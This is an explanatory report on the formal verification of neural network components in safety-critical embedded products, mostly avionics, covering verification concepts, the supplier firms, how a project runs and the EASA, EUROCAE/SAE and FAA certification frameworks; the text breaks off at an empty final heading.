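# Formal verification of neural network components in safety-critical embedded systems: industrial practice

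## Neural networks in embedded products and what a proof about them means

Formally verifying a neural network means proving mathematically that its output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set, or finding an input for which it does not. The approach comes from conventional software. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes how makers of avionics (aircraft electronics) already use program analysers such as Astrée, which checks C programs of up to a few million lines for run-time errors without executing them. Researchers have since adapted such methods to neural networks.

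An embedded network runs on a computer inside a product, such as aircraft equipment, an infrared fire detector or an industrial controller. It is usually small because the computer has little memory. A *component* performs one function in the product and consists of the trained network and the code that prepares its inputs and interprets its outputs.

### Three kinds of component

Some neural network components replace large lookup tables. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It chooses among five advisories (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side) based on seven quantities, including the distance to the other aircraft, the speeds of both aircraft and the previous advisory. The table holds a score for each advisory at 120 million combinations of these quantities and takes up over 2 GB. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018),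 in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, estimated that anything under 120 MB would fit older aircraft computers, and trained a network that approximates the table in 2.4 MB.

The networks that achieve this saving do not reproduce the table exactly. Where the table calls for a turn, one of them gave the same advisory in 90–94% of cases. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) treats this inexactness as a reason for concern in safety-critical use and proposes an exact form of compression instead. Recommended Cruise Level, a function from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace that suggests altitudes to pilots, is a similar but simpler component. It uses a compact network in place of an algorithm that needs heavy computation, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

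Other components estimate a quantity from sensor readings. Their input is a window of successive measurements from several sensors, and their output is a single number. For example, a Collins network estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, for use in ground maintenance. Collins and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, studied it in a project that reported in April 2023. Collins also contributed three networks of this type to VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verification programs, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

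Object detectors are the hardest of the three to analyse. A detector takes an image and returns boxes, each with a position, an object class and a confidence score. The same competition included a version of YOLOv2, a widely used detector, with a much smaller network in place of the original's main body to simplify verification. This version takes a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels, divides it into a 13 by 13 grid and proposes five boxes per cell, 845 in all.

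### What a network computes

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed *weights*, adds the products and a constant, and usually passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. The most common is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max(x,0)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training is the search for weights that give good outputs on example data. Once the engineers stop training and freeze the weights, the network is an ordinary mathematical function that always gives the same output for the same input (rounding aside), which is why it is possible to prove things about it.

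A toy network from Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, is small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its first output $y_1$ comes from three steps:

$$z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\quad z_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad y_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1+3z_2).$$

For $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, both $z_1$ and $z_2$ are 1, so $y_1$ is 4. Real components work the same way, with thousands or millions of weights.

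### Why testing leaves a gap

Engineers of conventional safety software trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it. They then test against the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and Collins, explain why tracing and coverage measurement don't work for neural networks. Nobody can tell which requirement a given weight serves, and every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage.

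The remaining option is testing on examples, which can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Five of the ACAS Xu inputs (a distance, two angles and two speeds) vary continuously. Dividing each into a thousand steps gives $10^{15}$ combinations, which would take over thirty years to test at a million per second. The small detector's image consists of 8,112 numbers. With 256 levels for each, the number of possible images has more than 19,000 digits. Almost all of those images are noise that no camera would produce, but the plausible ones still far outnumber the images in any test set.

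When a network approximates a lookup table, an engineer can at least run it at every point of the table's grid. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) do this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* for simplified, open-source relatives of the ACAS X systems, and store the points where the network errs in a small correction table. But measurements in flight rarely fall exactly on a grid point.

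By testing a network on a large enough sample, an engineer can bound its error on unseen data at a stated confidence level, provided that data is drawn in the same way as the sample. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, a Collins talk by Clavière, contrasts statistical bounds with the mathematical guarantee of a formal method. A statistical bound still allows the network to fail on rare inputs. Such a bound is good enough for many products, but it is less reassuring when one bad output can cause an accident.

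A neural network can give a wrong answer on an input that differs only slightly, often imperceptibly, from one it handles correctly. Such an input is called an *adversarial example*. Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce a dashboard-camera image in which turning one pixel green makes a network classify a red traffic light as green. They concede that this case is arguably artificial, but they also show a road sign on which someone had physically altered the digit 3. A bearing monitor may never face an attacker, but its sensors are noisy, and good results on recorded data do not establish that its network is steady on inputs that fall between the recorded ones.

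### Properties, proofs and counterexamples

A *property* is a precise statement of the form "for every input in this set, the output satisfies this condition". It holds when $N(X)\subseteq Y$, where $N$ is the network, $X$ is the input set and $Y$ is the set of acceptable outputs. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) gives an example from a set of ten that earlier researchers wrote for the ACAS Xu networks. If the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while one's own aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500.

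A *proof* shows that the condition holds for every input in $X$. A *counterexample* is an input in $X$ for which the condition fails. A *verifier* is a program that looks for a proof or a counterexample.

Suppose both inputs of the toy network range from 0 to 1. Then $z_1$ lies between 0 and 2 and $z_2$ between 0 and 1, so $y_1$ cannot exceed $2+3=5$. This proves that $y_1\le 6$ on the whole square, which contains infinitely many inputs. The statement $y_1\le 3$ is false, and the input (1, 0), with its output of 4, is a counterexample. The statement $y_1\le 4.5$ is true, because the maximum is 4, but the bound of 5 is too loose to prove it. The bound is loose because it combines $z_1=2$, which needs $x_2=1$, with $z_2=1$, which needs $x_2=0$.

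A verifier built on this estimate would be *sound*, meaning that it would never report a false property as proved. It would not be *complete*. Given enough time, a complete verifier always either proves the property or finds a counterexample, but this one would have to return "unknown" for $y_1\le 4.5$. Lemesle and colleagues note that computing the exact set of outputs of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method can grow extremely fast with the size of the network. Complete verifiers therefore run out of time on hard problems, and an undecided property gives the engineer no guarantee.

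An engineer can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim of proof has no such quick test, which is why soundness matters so much. The rules of VNN-COMP reflect this difference. Kaulen and colleagues explain that when two verifiers disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce an input that demonstrates it.

Properties also differ in how much of the input space they cover. A *local property* covers a neighbourhood of one recorded input, or a set of variations on it. The most common is local robustness, which holds if the network's answer stays the same whenever no input value changes by more than a small amount $\epsilon$. A *global property* covers the component's whole permitted input range. Many useful properties fall between the two, such as the ACAS Xu example above, which applies to one region of encounters defined in feet and feet per second.

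The kind of input largely determines whether a proof can cover a specified region of inputs or only the neighbourhoods of individual inputs. Distances and speeds have physical meaning, so an engineer can write down a region of them. Nobody knows how to write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, and Lemesle and colleagues give this as their reason for working locally on images. Local proofs for a thousand images cover only the neighbourhoods of those images, so the network's behaviour on images outside them remains unproven.

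### The four parts of a guarantee

Every guarantee of this kind has four parts, and it means little until all four have names. Here is one for an imaginary bearing monitor:

> For any readings within 5% of those recorded on one particular flight **(the input set)**, the network in release 4.2 of the monitor **(the exact model)** estimates a remaining life within 20 hours of its estimate for the recorded readings **(the output condition)**, if the calculation uses exact real numbers **(the arithmetic)**.

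A proof about a neural network applies to one particular set of weights. Retraining on a few extra flights produces a different function, and the old proof does not carry over to it. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes a design for ACAS Xu that uses 45 separate networks, so a proof about one of them does not cover the other 44. For the cut-down detector in the competition, the properties concern the network's raw outputs, and any later code that turns those outputs into a final list of objects lies outside the proof.

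The input set a proof covers can be much narrower than it looks. The robustness properties that Kaulen and colleagues list for the Collins life estimators cover disturbances of 5% to 40% in 2 to 16 input values. A proof for two disturbed values does not cover a fault that shifts every reading at once. Christensen and colleagues point out that agreement between network and table at every grid point is a different guarantee from agreement over the continuous regions between the points. A summary that mentions only "the entire input space" would not show which of the two was proved.

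The output condition needs equally close reading, since even standard definitions disagree. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define a classifier as locally robust at an input if it gives the *correct* label throughout the neighbourhood. Lemesle and colleagues require only that it give the same label as at the centre. Under this second definition, a network that labels a red light as green throughout the neighbourhood is robust. The imaginary monitor's guarantee has the same weakness, because an estimate of 900 hours for a bearing about to fail satisfies it as long as the estimate stays near 900.

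It is easy to forget that neural networks are defined with real numbers, but computers round. PyRAT, the verifier that Lemesle and colleagues built at the French research institute CEA-List, can round pessimistically at each step so that its bounds always contain the true real-number result. Users can switch this mode off to save time. Arithmetic differences also appeared at VNN-COMP, where some verifiers reported counterexamples with output values that did not match what the organisers' standard software computed from the same inputs. The organisers ended up ignoring the reported outputs and recomputing them. Urban and Miné accept that a tool may reason about idealised numbers, provided its makers state the limitation openly. A proof in real numbers is still useful, but someone then has to account for rounding on the device.

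### A proved network and a safe product

If all four parts are in order, the manufacturer knows that the network meets the property. But the manufacturer wants to know whether the product is safe, and that depends on much more than the network.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US aviation regulator, states that analysing an AI model in isolation is not sufficient for safety-critical aircraft applications. In its hypothetical system, cameras photograph the runway after touchdown, a network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing, and the autopilot uses these estimates to steer. Even a perfectly stable network would not compensate for a camera that had slipped on its mounting.

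ACAS Xu shows how far a proof about a network can be from a proof that the aircraft is safe. A property of one network concerns one set of scores at one instant, but a collision develops over many seconds, as each advisory changes the aircraft's path and therefore the next input. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* starts from a compact set of networks and the lack of a proof that the aircraft they steer could never collide.

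Even a property that looks like a full specification, such as requiring a network to agree everywhere with the table it replaces, may be a proxy for something else. When Julian and colleagues simulated millions of encounters, their network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency because it smoothed the jumps between grid points. A verifier checking for exact agreement would report some of those improvements as failures.

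## The firms that do the work and what a project requires

A manufacturer that wants a proof about a neural network can hire a specialist firm, work with a research institute, buy a tool for its own engineers, or build an in-house group with help from a university. The specialist firms are small, and most of the work that suppliers describe publicly is research.

### Who the suppliers are

Numalis, a firm in Montpellier, began with conventional software. Numalis recounts in *Ensuring technology serves society’s best interests* that Arnault Ioualalen founded it in 2015 with Matthieu Martel, his doctoral supervisor, to turn his research into a product that would make critical avionics code more accurate. The DGA, the French defence procurement agency, later supported the firm's move into neural networks. Numalis' *Projects Consortium* lists an early DGA project, CALVINN (2018–2020), which aimed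 to define the first tools and drew on experts from Thales, Safran, Renault and other manufacturers.

Numalis's analyser, Saimple, takes a recorded input and a type of disturbance, builds a mathematical shape that contains every disturbed version of the input, and calculates a second shape that contains all the resulting outputs. If the input shows a runway and the second shape lies entirely within the class "runway", the network will recognise the runway in every disturbed version. Numalis gave its staff as 23 in an undated presentation and mentioned 25 experts in a 2024 press release. The release announced a partnership with LGM, an engineering group of 1,500 people, in which LGM works on the safety and reliability of the complete system and Numalis on the neural network inside it.

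Alessio Lomuscio, a professor at Imperial College London, launched Safe Intelligence in 2021 to sell verification methods from his department. In February 2025 the company raised £4.15 million in seed (early-stage) funding, which its lead investor, Amadeus Capital Partners, announced in *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to deliver advanced validation for reliable AI* (2025). Its software searches for small input changes that make a model fail, then adjusts the model to make it more robust. The company was then opening an early access programme that gives clients in finance, mobility, robotics and aviation the tools, validation of their models and hands-on support.

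CEA-List, the institute that built PyRAT, works directly with industrial partners. It also develops CAISAR, a platform that brings several verification programs together. CAISAR is open source, but companies need a licence from CEA-List to use PyRAT.

MathWorks, which makes the engineering software MATLAB, sells tools, and the client's own staff do the analysis. Its *AI Verification* describes a library that computes output bounds and checks robustness, and an add-on that connects the library to α,β-CROWN, a verifier from university researchers. It also publishes a worked case study of an airborne system for engineers to follow.

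Some manufacturers do the work themselves. A research group at Collins Aerospace tries out verifiers on its own networks, as Liu explains in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*. Liu also leads a team from Collins and the University of Texas at Austin in a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The Israeli defence manufacturer Elbit has worked similarly with the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

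Other firms, such as Galois, an American formal methods specialist, have relevant skills but are more cautious about what they can offer. Galois' *Formal methods + AI* warns that current methods are insufficient for the vast majority of machine learning models and calls for new research.

A buyer will find little independent evidence for comparing the two specialist firms, Numalis and Safe Intelligence. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 competing tools, all from university teams except PyRAT, which finished third, and one by an unaffiliated developer. Neither firm took part. This doesn't mean their tools are weak, but a buyer has to test them on its own networks.

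### Advertising, paid work and research

Suppliers' websites rarely distinguish sales from research projects. Numalis' *Transform AI into a Controlled and Auditable Industrial Asset* lists MBDA, Safran, SNCF, EASA and others without explaining what, if anything, each of them bought. CEA-List's *PyRAT's successful performance in a formal verification competition* calls the tool "already deployed in industrial use cases", which could mean routine use or a single study. CEA-List's *Reliable neural network AIs guaranteed* (2022) gives a little more detail on one of those cases, in which the energy engineering company Technip Energies approached the institute for help. Silverman's *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI*, an article for Imperial College, mentions work with partners on lending decisions and autonomous cargo aircraft but names no client.

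| Supplier and component | Industrial party | Named as sponsor? | Work described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numalis: detectors of railway signs, 2021–2023 | SNCF, the French state railway | Yes | Analysis of networks that autonomous trains could carry, and a validation method |
| Numalis: classifiers for defence, 2021–2022 | MBDA, a missile maker | Yes | Help with validation and with understanding robustness |
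| CEA-List: anomaly detector for offshore drilling platforms | Technip Energies | No, but it asked for the work | Safety assessment, validation tools and methods |
| CEA-List: weld inspection from images | Renault | No | Robustness assessment for a production line |
| CEA-List: drone collision avoidance | Airbus | No | Safety of an embedded network |
| Silverman on Safe Intelligence: control of cargo aircraft | Unnamed | No | Work on systems still under development |

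SNCF and MBDA are the clearest examples of industrial customers paying a specialist firm, and they paid for studies. Renault's weld inspection is used in a factory, not in a vehicle. None of these accounts identifies an embedded product in service whose neural network a supplier had formally verified. Such products may exist, since defence and aviation companies have reasons not to disclose them, but a new client cannot ask to see them.

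### A project step by step

Suppliers don't publish their contracts, but the likely course of a project is fairly clear from their product descriptions and from what a verifier needs in order to run.

The client first chooses a component, then has to describe the network's structure and explain what happens in the product when the output is wrong. Every tool has limits, so the supplier can rule a component out. Numalis supports networks for images, time series and tabular data, and some simpler kinds of model, but describes its work on language as ongoing research. Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, handles only two common types of layer with ReLU activations. Size is less of a barrier than it used to be. A company profile by the conference organiser AI Engineer cites a 2025 research account in which Safe Intelligence reported validating image classifiers with up to 300 million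 parameters, although the method is sound only under specified conditions. The client also has to decide whether it needs a proof. Numalis acknowledges in *Neural network validation* that testing will be enough in some cases.

Next, the client must give the supplier a file containing all the network's weights, usually in ONNX, a standard exchange format. The client also provides the code that surrounds the network, the product's operating limits and, for local properties, the recorded inputs. The client decides where the analysis runs. Numalis, for example, offers Saimple both as a hosted service and as an installation on the client's own computers.

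Without the weights, a supplier can look for failures but cannot prove that there are none. The VNN-COMP entry SobolBox, for example, ignores a network's internal structure and observes only its outputs. It samples many inputs, then searches around the inputs that gave the most extreme outputs. Ladner and colleagues explain that this can find a real counterexample, but when SobolBox reports that a property holds, the result is unsound.

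Agreeing on the properties takes the most judgement. *Spec-Driven Testing for Agents With a Brain the Size of a Planet* (Willmott, 2026), by the chief executive of Safe Intelligence, gives the example of a runway detector that has to work at sunrise, at sunset and in fog. The client has to specify how much fog and camera shake the detector must handle, because it knows where the aircraft will fly and how large an error the rest of the system can absorb. The supplier's job is to turn those numbers into formulas and to warn the client when a requirement can't be expressed mathematically. Numalis notes that few people at a client usually have the expertise to model disturbances such as fog. The client approves the final wording because it will have to defend that wording to others.

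A trial run on a few properties then shows whether the full run is worth paying for. It first checks that the tool can read the network and returns valid answers. Agate, another VNN-COMP entry, could not process certain operations, and a last-minute bug made it return invalid counterexamples. A trial also shows how much a simple method can settle. Kaulen entered a deliberately minimal verifier, SuperSimple, to find out what a non-expert with modest computers could achieve. It searches for a counterexample, attempts one proof with simple bounds, and then stops. It finished ninth, ahead of four other tools. The supplier can use the trial results to estimate the remaining effort, and the client then decides whether to continue, narrow the properties or change the network.

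For the full run, the client freezes one release of the network and limits the total computing time. The supplier chooses the tool's settings and a time limit for each property. If the tool finds a counterexample, the client's engineers judge whether that input could occur in service. If it could, they can retrain the network, add a safeguard outside it or restrict the conditions in which the product may operate.

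The supplier's report has to list the properties the tool proved, those it disproved and those it could not decide. Saimple timestamps each validation and generates documents for the client's quality process. The client decides whether the results are good enough for its safety case. If the product needs official approval, the regulator makes the final decision.

### What makes projects difficult to sell

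Confidentiality is an obstacle from the start. Anyone who has the weights can copy the component, and the operating limits may be just as sensitive. An opponent who sees a property specifying how much fog a military sensor can tolerate learns when the sensor will be unreliable, and would learn even more from a counterexample. Installing the tool on the client's premises keeps the files in the building, but the supplier's specialists still need to see much of this information to help write the properties and interpret the failures.

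Those specialists are scarce. A firm of about 25 people can run only a limited number of projects at once, and Ladner and colleagues note that the leading verifiers are complex to configure. Writing a verifier is getting easier, however. Wehbe and Bak of Stony Brook University created vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and it came second in VNN-COMP 2026. Their older tool, nnenum, came eleventh. Both already knew the field, so their success doesn't show that a newcomer could do the same. It does suggest that the shortage will increasingly be of people who can write a good property and understand a failed one, since that work depends on facts about operating conditions that a coding assistant doesn't have, such as how much fog an aircraft will meet.

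Computing costs are modest for small components but hard to predict. The competition sets 62 problems for the three Collins life estimators, with a combined time limit of six hours. Most teams ran their tools on a rented machine with 32 virtual processors and one graphics card. The complete competition allows each tool up to 147.5 hours, and the organisers published their evaluation software so that teams could test on their own servers, because they consider running every entry expensive. These times are limits, and a property that is still undecided when time runs out may need far longer. Software licences can add to the cost. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, requires the commercial optimiser Gurobi for some problems, and the free licence for PyRAT covers only academic research.

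None of these sources gives the price of a whole project, so a manufacturer has to ask for a quotation. Numalis's presentation lists licences, maintenance, audits and training without prices, and neither Amadeus nor Imperial College says what clients pay for Safe Intelligence's early access programme.

Retraining makes verification a recurring expense, because a proof applies only to one set of weights. Much of the work of writing the properties carries over to the next release, but engineers have to run the tool again and examine any new failures. Numalis designed Saimple so that clients can run it from scripts each time they change the network and compare the robustness of successive versions. A licence and a trained engineer make more sense than a one-off study for a component that changes often, though a manufacturer that rarely updates a certified product may prefer the study.

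Suppliers also depend heavily on public money. Public bodies sponsored 12 of the 14 projects that Numalis lists. The European Commission sponsored six, the DGA three, and the European Space Agency, the Occitanie region and the public investment bank Bpifrance one each. The list covers joint projects but not ordinary licence sales, so it does not show how the firm earns most of its income. CAISAR came out of Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trusted AI, and the Collins team with the University of Texas works for DARPA. Public contracts keep specialists employed while the market develops, but the sponsor picks the subject and the work may be divided among many participants. Numalis was one of nearly forty in a European project on defence against drones.

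### Demand and the move into other services

Manufacturers have little reason to pay for a proof until a regulator requires one or accepts it in place of other evidence. When Numalis and LGM announced their partnership in 2024, they acknowledged that the framework for applying the European Union's AI Act in industry had yet to be written. Numalis promotes formal proof as a way to answer an examiner's objections, but this helps only if an examiner raises them. Manjari Chandran-Ramesh, a partner at Amadeus Capital Partners, describes banks and insurers that keep complex models out of regulated work because they doubt the models' robustness. Her account is not neutral, because she has invested in a company that sells a solution to this problem, and firms that are reluctant to use a model may not be willing to pay to verify it.

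Both specialist firms have added services that don't involve proofs. In early 2024 Numalis worked with the University of Montpellier, the Montpellier metropolitan authority and another company to help launch a standardised test of employees' AI skills. Numalis now advertises staff certification and AI governance advice alongside model validation on its website.

Safe Intelligence has moved into testing AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks for users. Its product, Spec27, entered early access in 2026. The client describes what the agent should and should not do (for example, it must never offer a discount above 10%), and the software generates test cases from that description. Willmott explains in *Spec27* that language models and their range of possible inputs are enormous, and that a tester often has no access to the model. Spec27 therefore works through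 the same interface as an ordinary user and provides test results, not proofs. The 2025 funding announcement predicted that some of the company's existing techniques would eventually apply to language models.

This move could mean that too few clients wanted formal verification, or only that many more companies now have agents to test. The company still offers its verification tools, and without sales figures for either product, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. Spec27 is easier to sell because clients can use it without disclosing any weights or waiting for a certification rule.

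## What certification rules ask for

Aviation has the most detailed rules for neural networks in safety-related products, although most of them are still drafts. No adopted aviation rule requires a manufacturer to prove anything mathematically about a network. The drafts and interim guidance specify which networks a manufacturer may use. They also call for evidence of robustness, which could include a mathematical proof, but don't prescribe how to obtain it.

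Aviation engineers classify how severe the effects of a failure could be using a *design assurance level* (DAL), which runs from A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no effect on safety). The level determines how rigorously the manufacturer has to develop and check the equipment. Recommended Cruise Level, the Collins function that suggests altitudes to pilots, is at level D, while the hypothetical system that would steer an aircraft along the runway after touchdown is at level A.

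### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Engineers can't trace requirements to trained weights, so EASA asks for *learning assurance*. EASA defines this, in a passage quoted by Bezzecchi and colleagues, as the planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that a team has found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The finished component has to meet its requirements at a stated level of performance. It also has to be robust and to generalise, which means performing well on inputs outside its training data. The definition requires "sufficient" generalisation and robustness but gives no figure, so the applicant has to propose and justify one.

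The work follows a W-shaped process, which came out of a project by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of camera-based avionics. The project reported in March 2020. In conventional V-shaped development, engineers work down one side from the system's requirements to the code, then back up the other, testing each stage against what they specified on the way down. The W adds a second V for learning.

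Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the steps in a draft standard that European and American committees are writing together. In the first V, the team writes requirements for the component and lays out its architecture. It collects and prepares data, splits it into training, validation and test sets, and trains and optimises the model. It then checks the datasets, the data processing and the trained model against their requirements. In the second V, the team implements the model in ordinary software and hardware, to which the existing standards apply unchanged, and works up to tests of the complete system.

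The middle peak of the W-shaped process is the natural place for a proof, because the team has frozen the weights but has not yet converted the model for the device. A proof about the trained model does not automatically hold for the converted one. EASA expects the applicant to document every transformation between the trained model and the onboard version, and to demonstrate that none degrades the model's behaviour.

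### What a proof can contribute

EASA's guidance sets objectives and leaves the methods largely open. Formal methods suit some of those objectives much better than others.

A proof of local robustness establishes almost exactly one of the properties certification rules ask for, stability under small changes or noise in the input. However, the proof applies only near recorded inputs, and EASA wants the component to be robust under all foreseeable conditions. For a component with a few bounded inputs, an engineer may be able to cover the remaining conditions by proving a global property, which holds over the whole input range.

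For EASA, robustness also includes behaviour in adverse or abnormal situations. A verifier can help only if someone can describe the situation as a set of inputs, which is easier for a temperature sensor stuck at zero than for a half-flooded runway seen through a dirty lens.

Unintended behaviour is harder still, because a proof can exclude only behaviour that an engineer thought to write down. An engineer might prove, for example, that an altitude adviser never suggests a level above the aircraft's ceiling, but the proof would not show whether there are other bad behaviours. Regulators also use the term more narrowly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses it to mean whatever the model outputs when the input lies outside the operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers designed the component. To prove anything about those outputs, the team first has to decide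 how the component should handle such inputs.

EASA objective LM-04 calls for quantifiable bounds on generalisation. Bezzecchi and colleagues list robustness guarantees among the analyses that can support it, along with extensive testing on varied data. Robustness guarantees support it only indirectly, because a stable network can still give wrong outputs.

A proof contributes least to explainability, which EASA treats as a separate part of its framework. Developers and certifiers need to understand the model well enough to justify its behaviour, and pilots must be able to interpret its outputs. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance. A verifier can prove that an output stays below a limit without giving a reason people can follow, so even a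 complete set of proofs would not answer the pilots' objection.

### Where EASA's rules stand

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI (NPA 2025-07) on 10 November 2025. The official title, given in the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), refers to detailed specifications with "acceptable means of compliance" and guidance material. An acceptable means of compliance is a method that the regulator has agreed in advance to recognise, though applicants may use a different one if they can show that it meets the rule. Formal verification would most naturally enter the rules as one of these methods. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it is being explored for this purpose, along with monitors that watch a component in operation and automated generation of test data. An applicant in Europe may therefore offer a proof as evidence, but has no assurance yet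 that EASA will give credit for it.

The proposal is some way from being law. AVweb reported in September 2026 that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. The text is also deliberately general. A second proposal will connect the framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation, and was expected during 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

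In the meantime, applicants work from EASA's concept papers, which are guidance. EASA already applies them to real projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a single product. A recommendation can therefore become binding on one applicant years before it binds the industry. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year.

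The latest finished concept paper is Issue 2, from March 2024. EASA released a proposed Issue 3 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), Issue 3 adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI and "Level 3" applications. The levels describe how work is divided between people and the system. At Level 1 the system assists a person, and at Level 2 it acts under human oversight. At Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention, and the user may be remote or absent. The levels are independent of the DAL, which depends on the consequences of failure. NPA 2025-07 covers Levels 1 and 2.

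The DAL matters more for formal verification. EASA has announced that it will at first accept only applications whose machine learning components contain no item at level A or B and are trained by *offline supervised learning*, which uses examples with known answers and ends before the network enters service. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute this to limited operating experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. Placing the network deep inside a larger system doesn't avoid the restriction, because EASA allows no reduction in assurance level on that ground. The agency told Halldale that the November proposal also limits criticality at first and rules out learning in service. However, Aviación al Día reports that the proposal's scope includes unsupervised learning, which uses examples without known answers.

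In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants where the boundaries of the operational domain lie, whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how they verified that the model generalises and is robust. A well-written property answers part of the last question, and writing it requires the applicant to define the domain's boundaries. The paper mentions robustness testing but not formal proof. It also recommends qualifying any tool whose output an organisation relies on without an independent check, which would affect verifiers too.

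### The joint standard and its limit

The detailed working method is to come from a joint standard by two organizations that write standards for aviation equipment. EUROCAE, in Europe, calls it ED-324, and SAE International, in the United States, calls it ARP6983. Their joint committee, which includes regulators, has worked on AI since 2019. The European and US authorities already accept one common standard for conventional software, and the industry hopes they will do the same for AI. Otherwise a manufacturer may have to certify the same network twice.

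SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes the scope of the draft standard as of August 2025. The draft covers models that are trained offline on labelled examples and do not adapt afterwards. It applies up to DAL C and the corresponding levels for ground-based air traffic equipment. Manufacturers must still carry out the usual functional hazard analysis, and they can't use the standard if the result is higher than level C.

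The standard deals with the *machine learning constituent*, which matches what earlier sections call a component. It consists of one or more models and the data processing they need, so the applicant also needs evidence for the code around the network.

Publication of ED-324 has slipped. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development, and the working group's page, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The accompanying use cases, meant to show how to apply the standard, have a target of 30 June 2027, so the first applicants may have to apply it without them.

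The first edition seems likely to keep the limit at level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee had not agreed on even initial guidance for levels A and B. The plan for a second edition includes more learning techniques, such as reinforcement learning, but does not mention higher assurance levels.

As a result, the functions that would benefit most from a proof are above the limit. If an altitude adviser makes a poor suggestion, the aircraft burns more fuel or the pilot ignores it, so good test results may be enough. But one bad output from a network that steers the aircraft on the runway could cause a catastrophe, so a method that covers every input in a region would be valuable. Neither EASA's interim policy nor the draft standard provides a way to approve the steering network.

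ED-324 limits only the scope of a standard, so a manufacturer with a level B function could in principle propose its own method. EASA's policy rules that out in Europe for now, because the agency won't initially accept such applications whatever the evidence. Excluding the higher levels until assurance techniques have a record is somewhat circular, because few applicants at the lower levels have a strong reason to pay for proofs, so the record grows slowly. EASA intends to revisit the limits as techniques improve, and manufacturers that volunteer proofs for level C and D functions would give it evidence to consider.

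### The American route

The FAA has not written general rules. It prefers to learn from individual applications and agrees on the evidence for each in a document called an issue paper. Collins used this route for Recommended Cruise Level, which it chose partly because the risk was low. The company described the network, its operational design domain, and its training data and process, and submitted test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA approved an issue paper that sets out this means of compliance, but did not relax the normal requirements for the network's level. The verification evidence that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe consists of test results, so a network at level D can obtain an agreed route to approval without a formal proof.

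The FAA is also concerned that the ED-324 draft concentrates on the development process and pays too little attention to evaluating the finished product. In meetings with industry, it has described six characteristics for which it expects applicants to write requirements and supply evidence. The first two columns of the table below follow Bezzecchi and colleagues. The third is an assessment based on what a verifier calculates, and the FAA has not endorsed it.

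| Characteristic | Meaning | What a proof can add |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data | Nothing, because running the network on the data settles it |
| Behaviour | The outputs for inputs inside and outside the operational design domain | It can exclude a stated bad output over a whole region |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in use | Little, because the right answers for new inputs are unknown |
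| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | Little, for the same reason |
| Sensitivity | The change in the output when the input changes | A guaranteed limit on that change over a stated set |
| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover the valid inputs | Nothing about the data, though it can check the network between data points |

Formal verification fits rather well with the FAA's emphasis on the product. A proof concerns the trained network itself and holds regardless of how carefully the developers managed their training data. Under a process-based standard, the same proof would be one of many pieces of evidence.

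### What the MLEAP project examined

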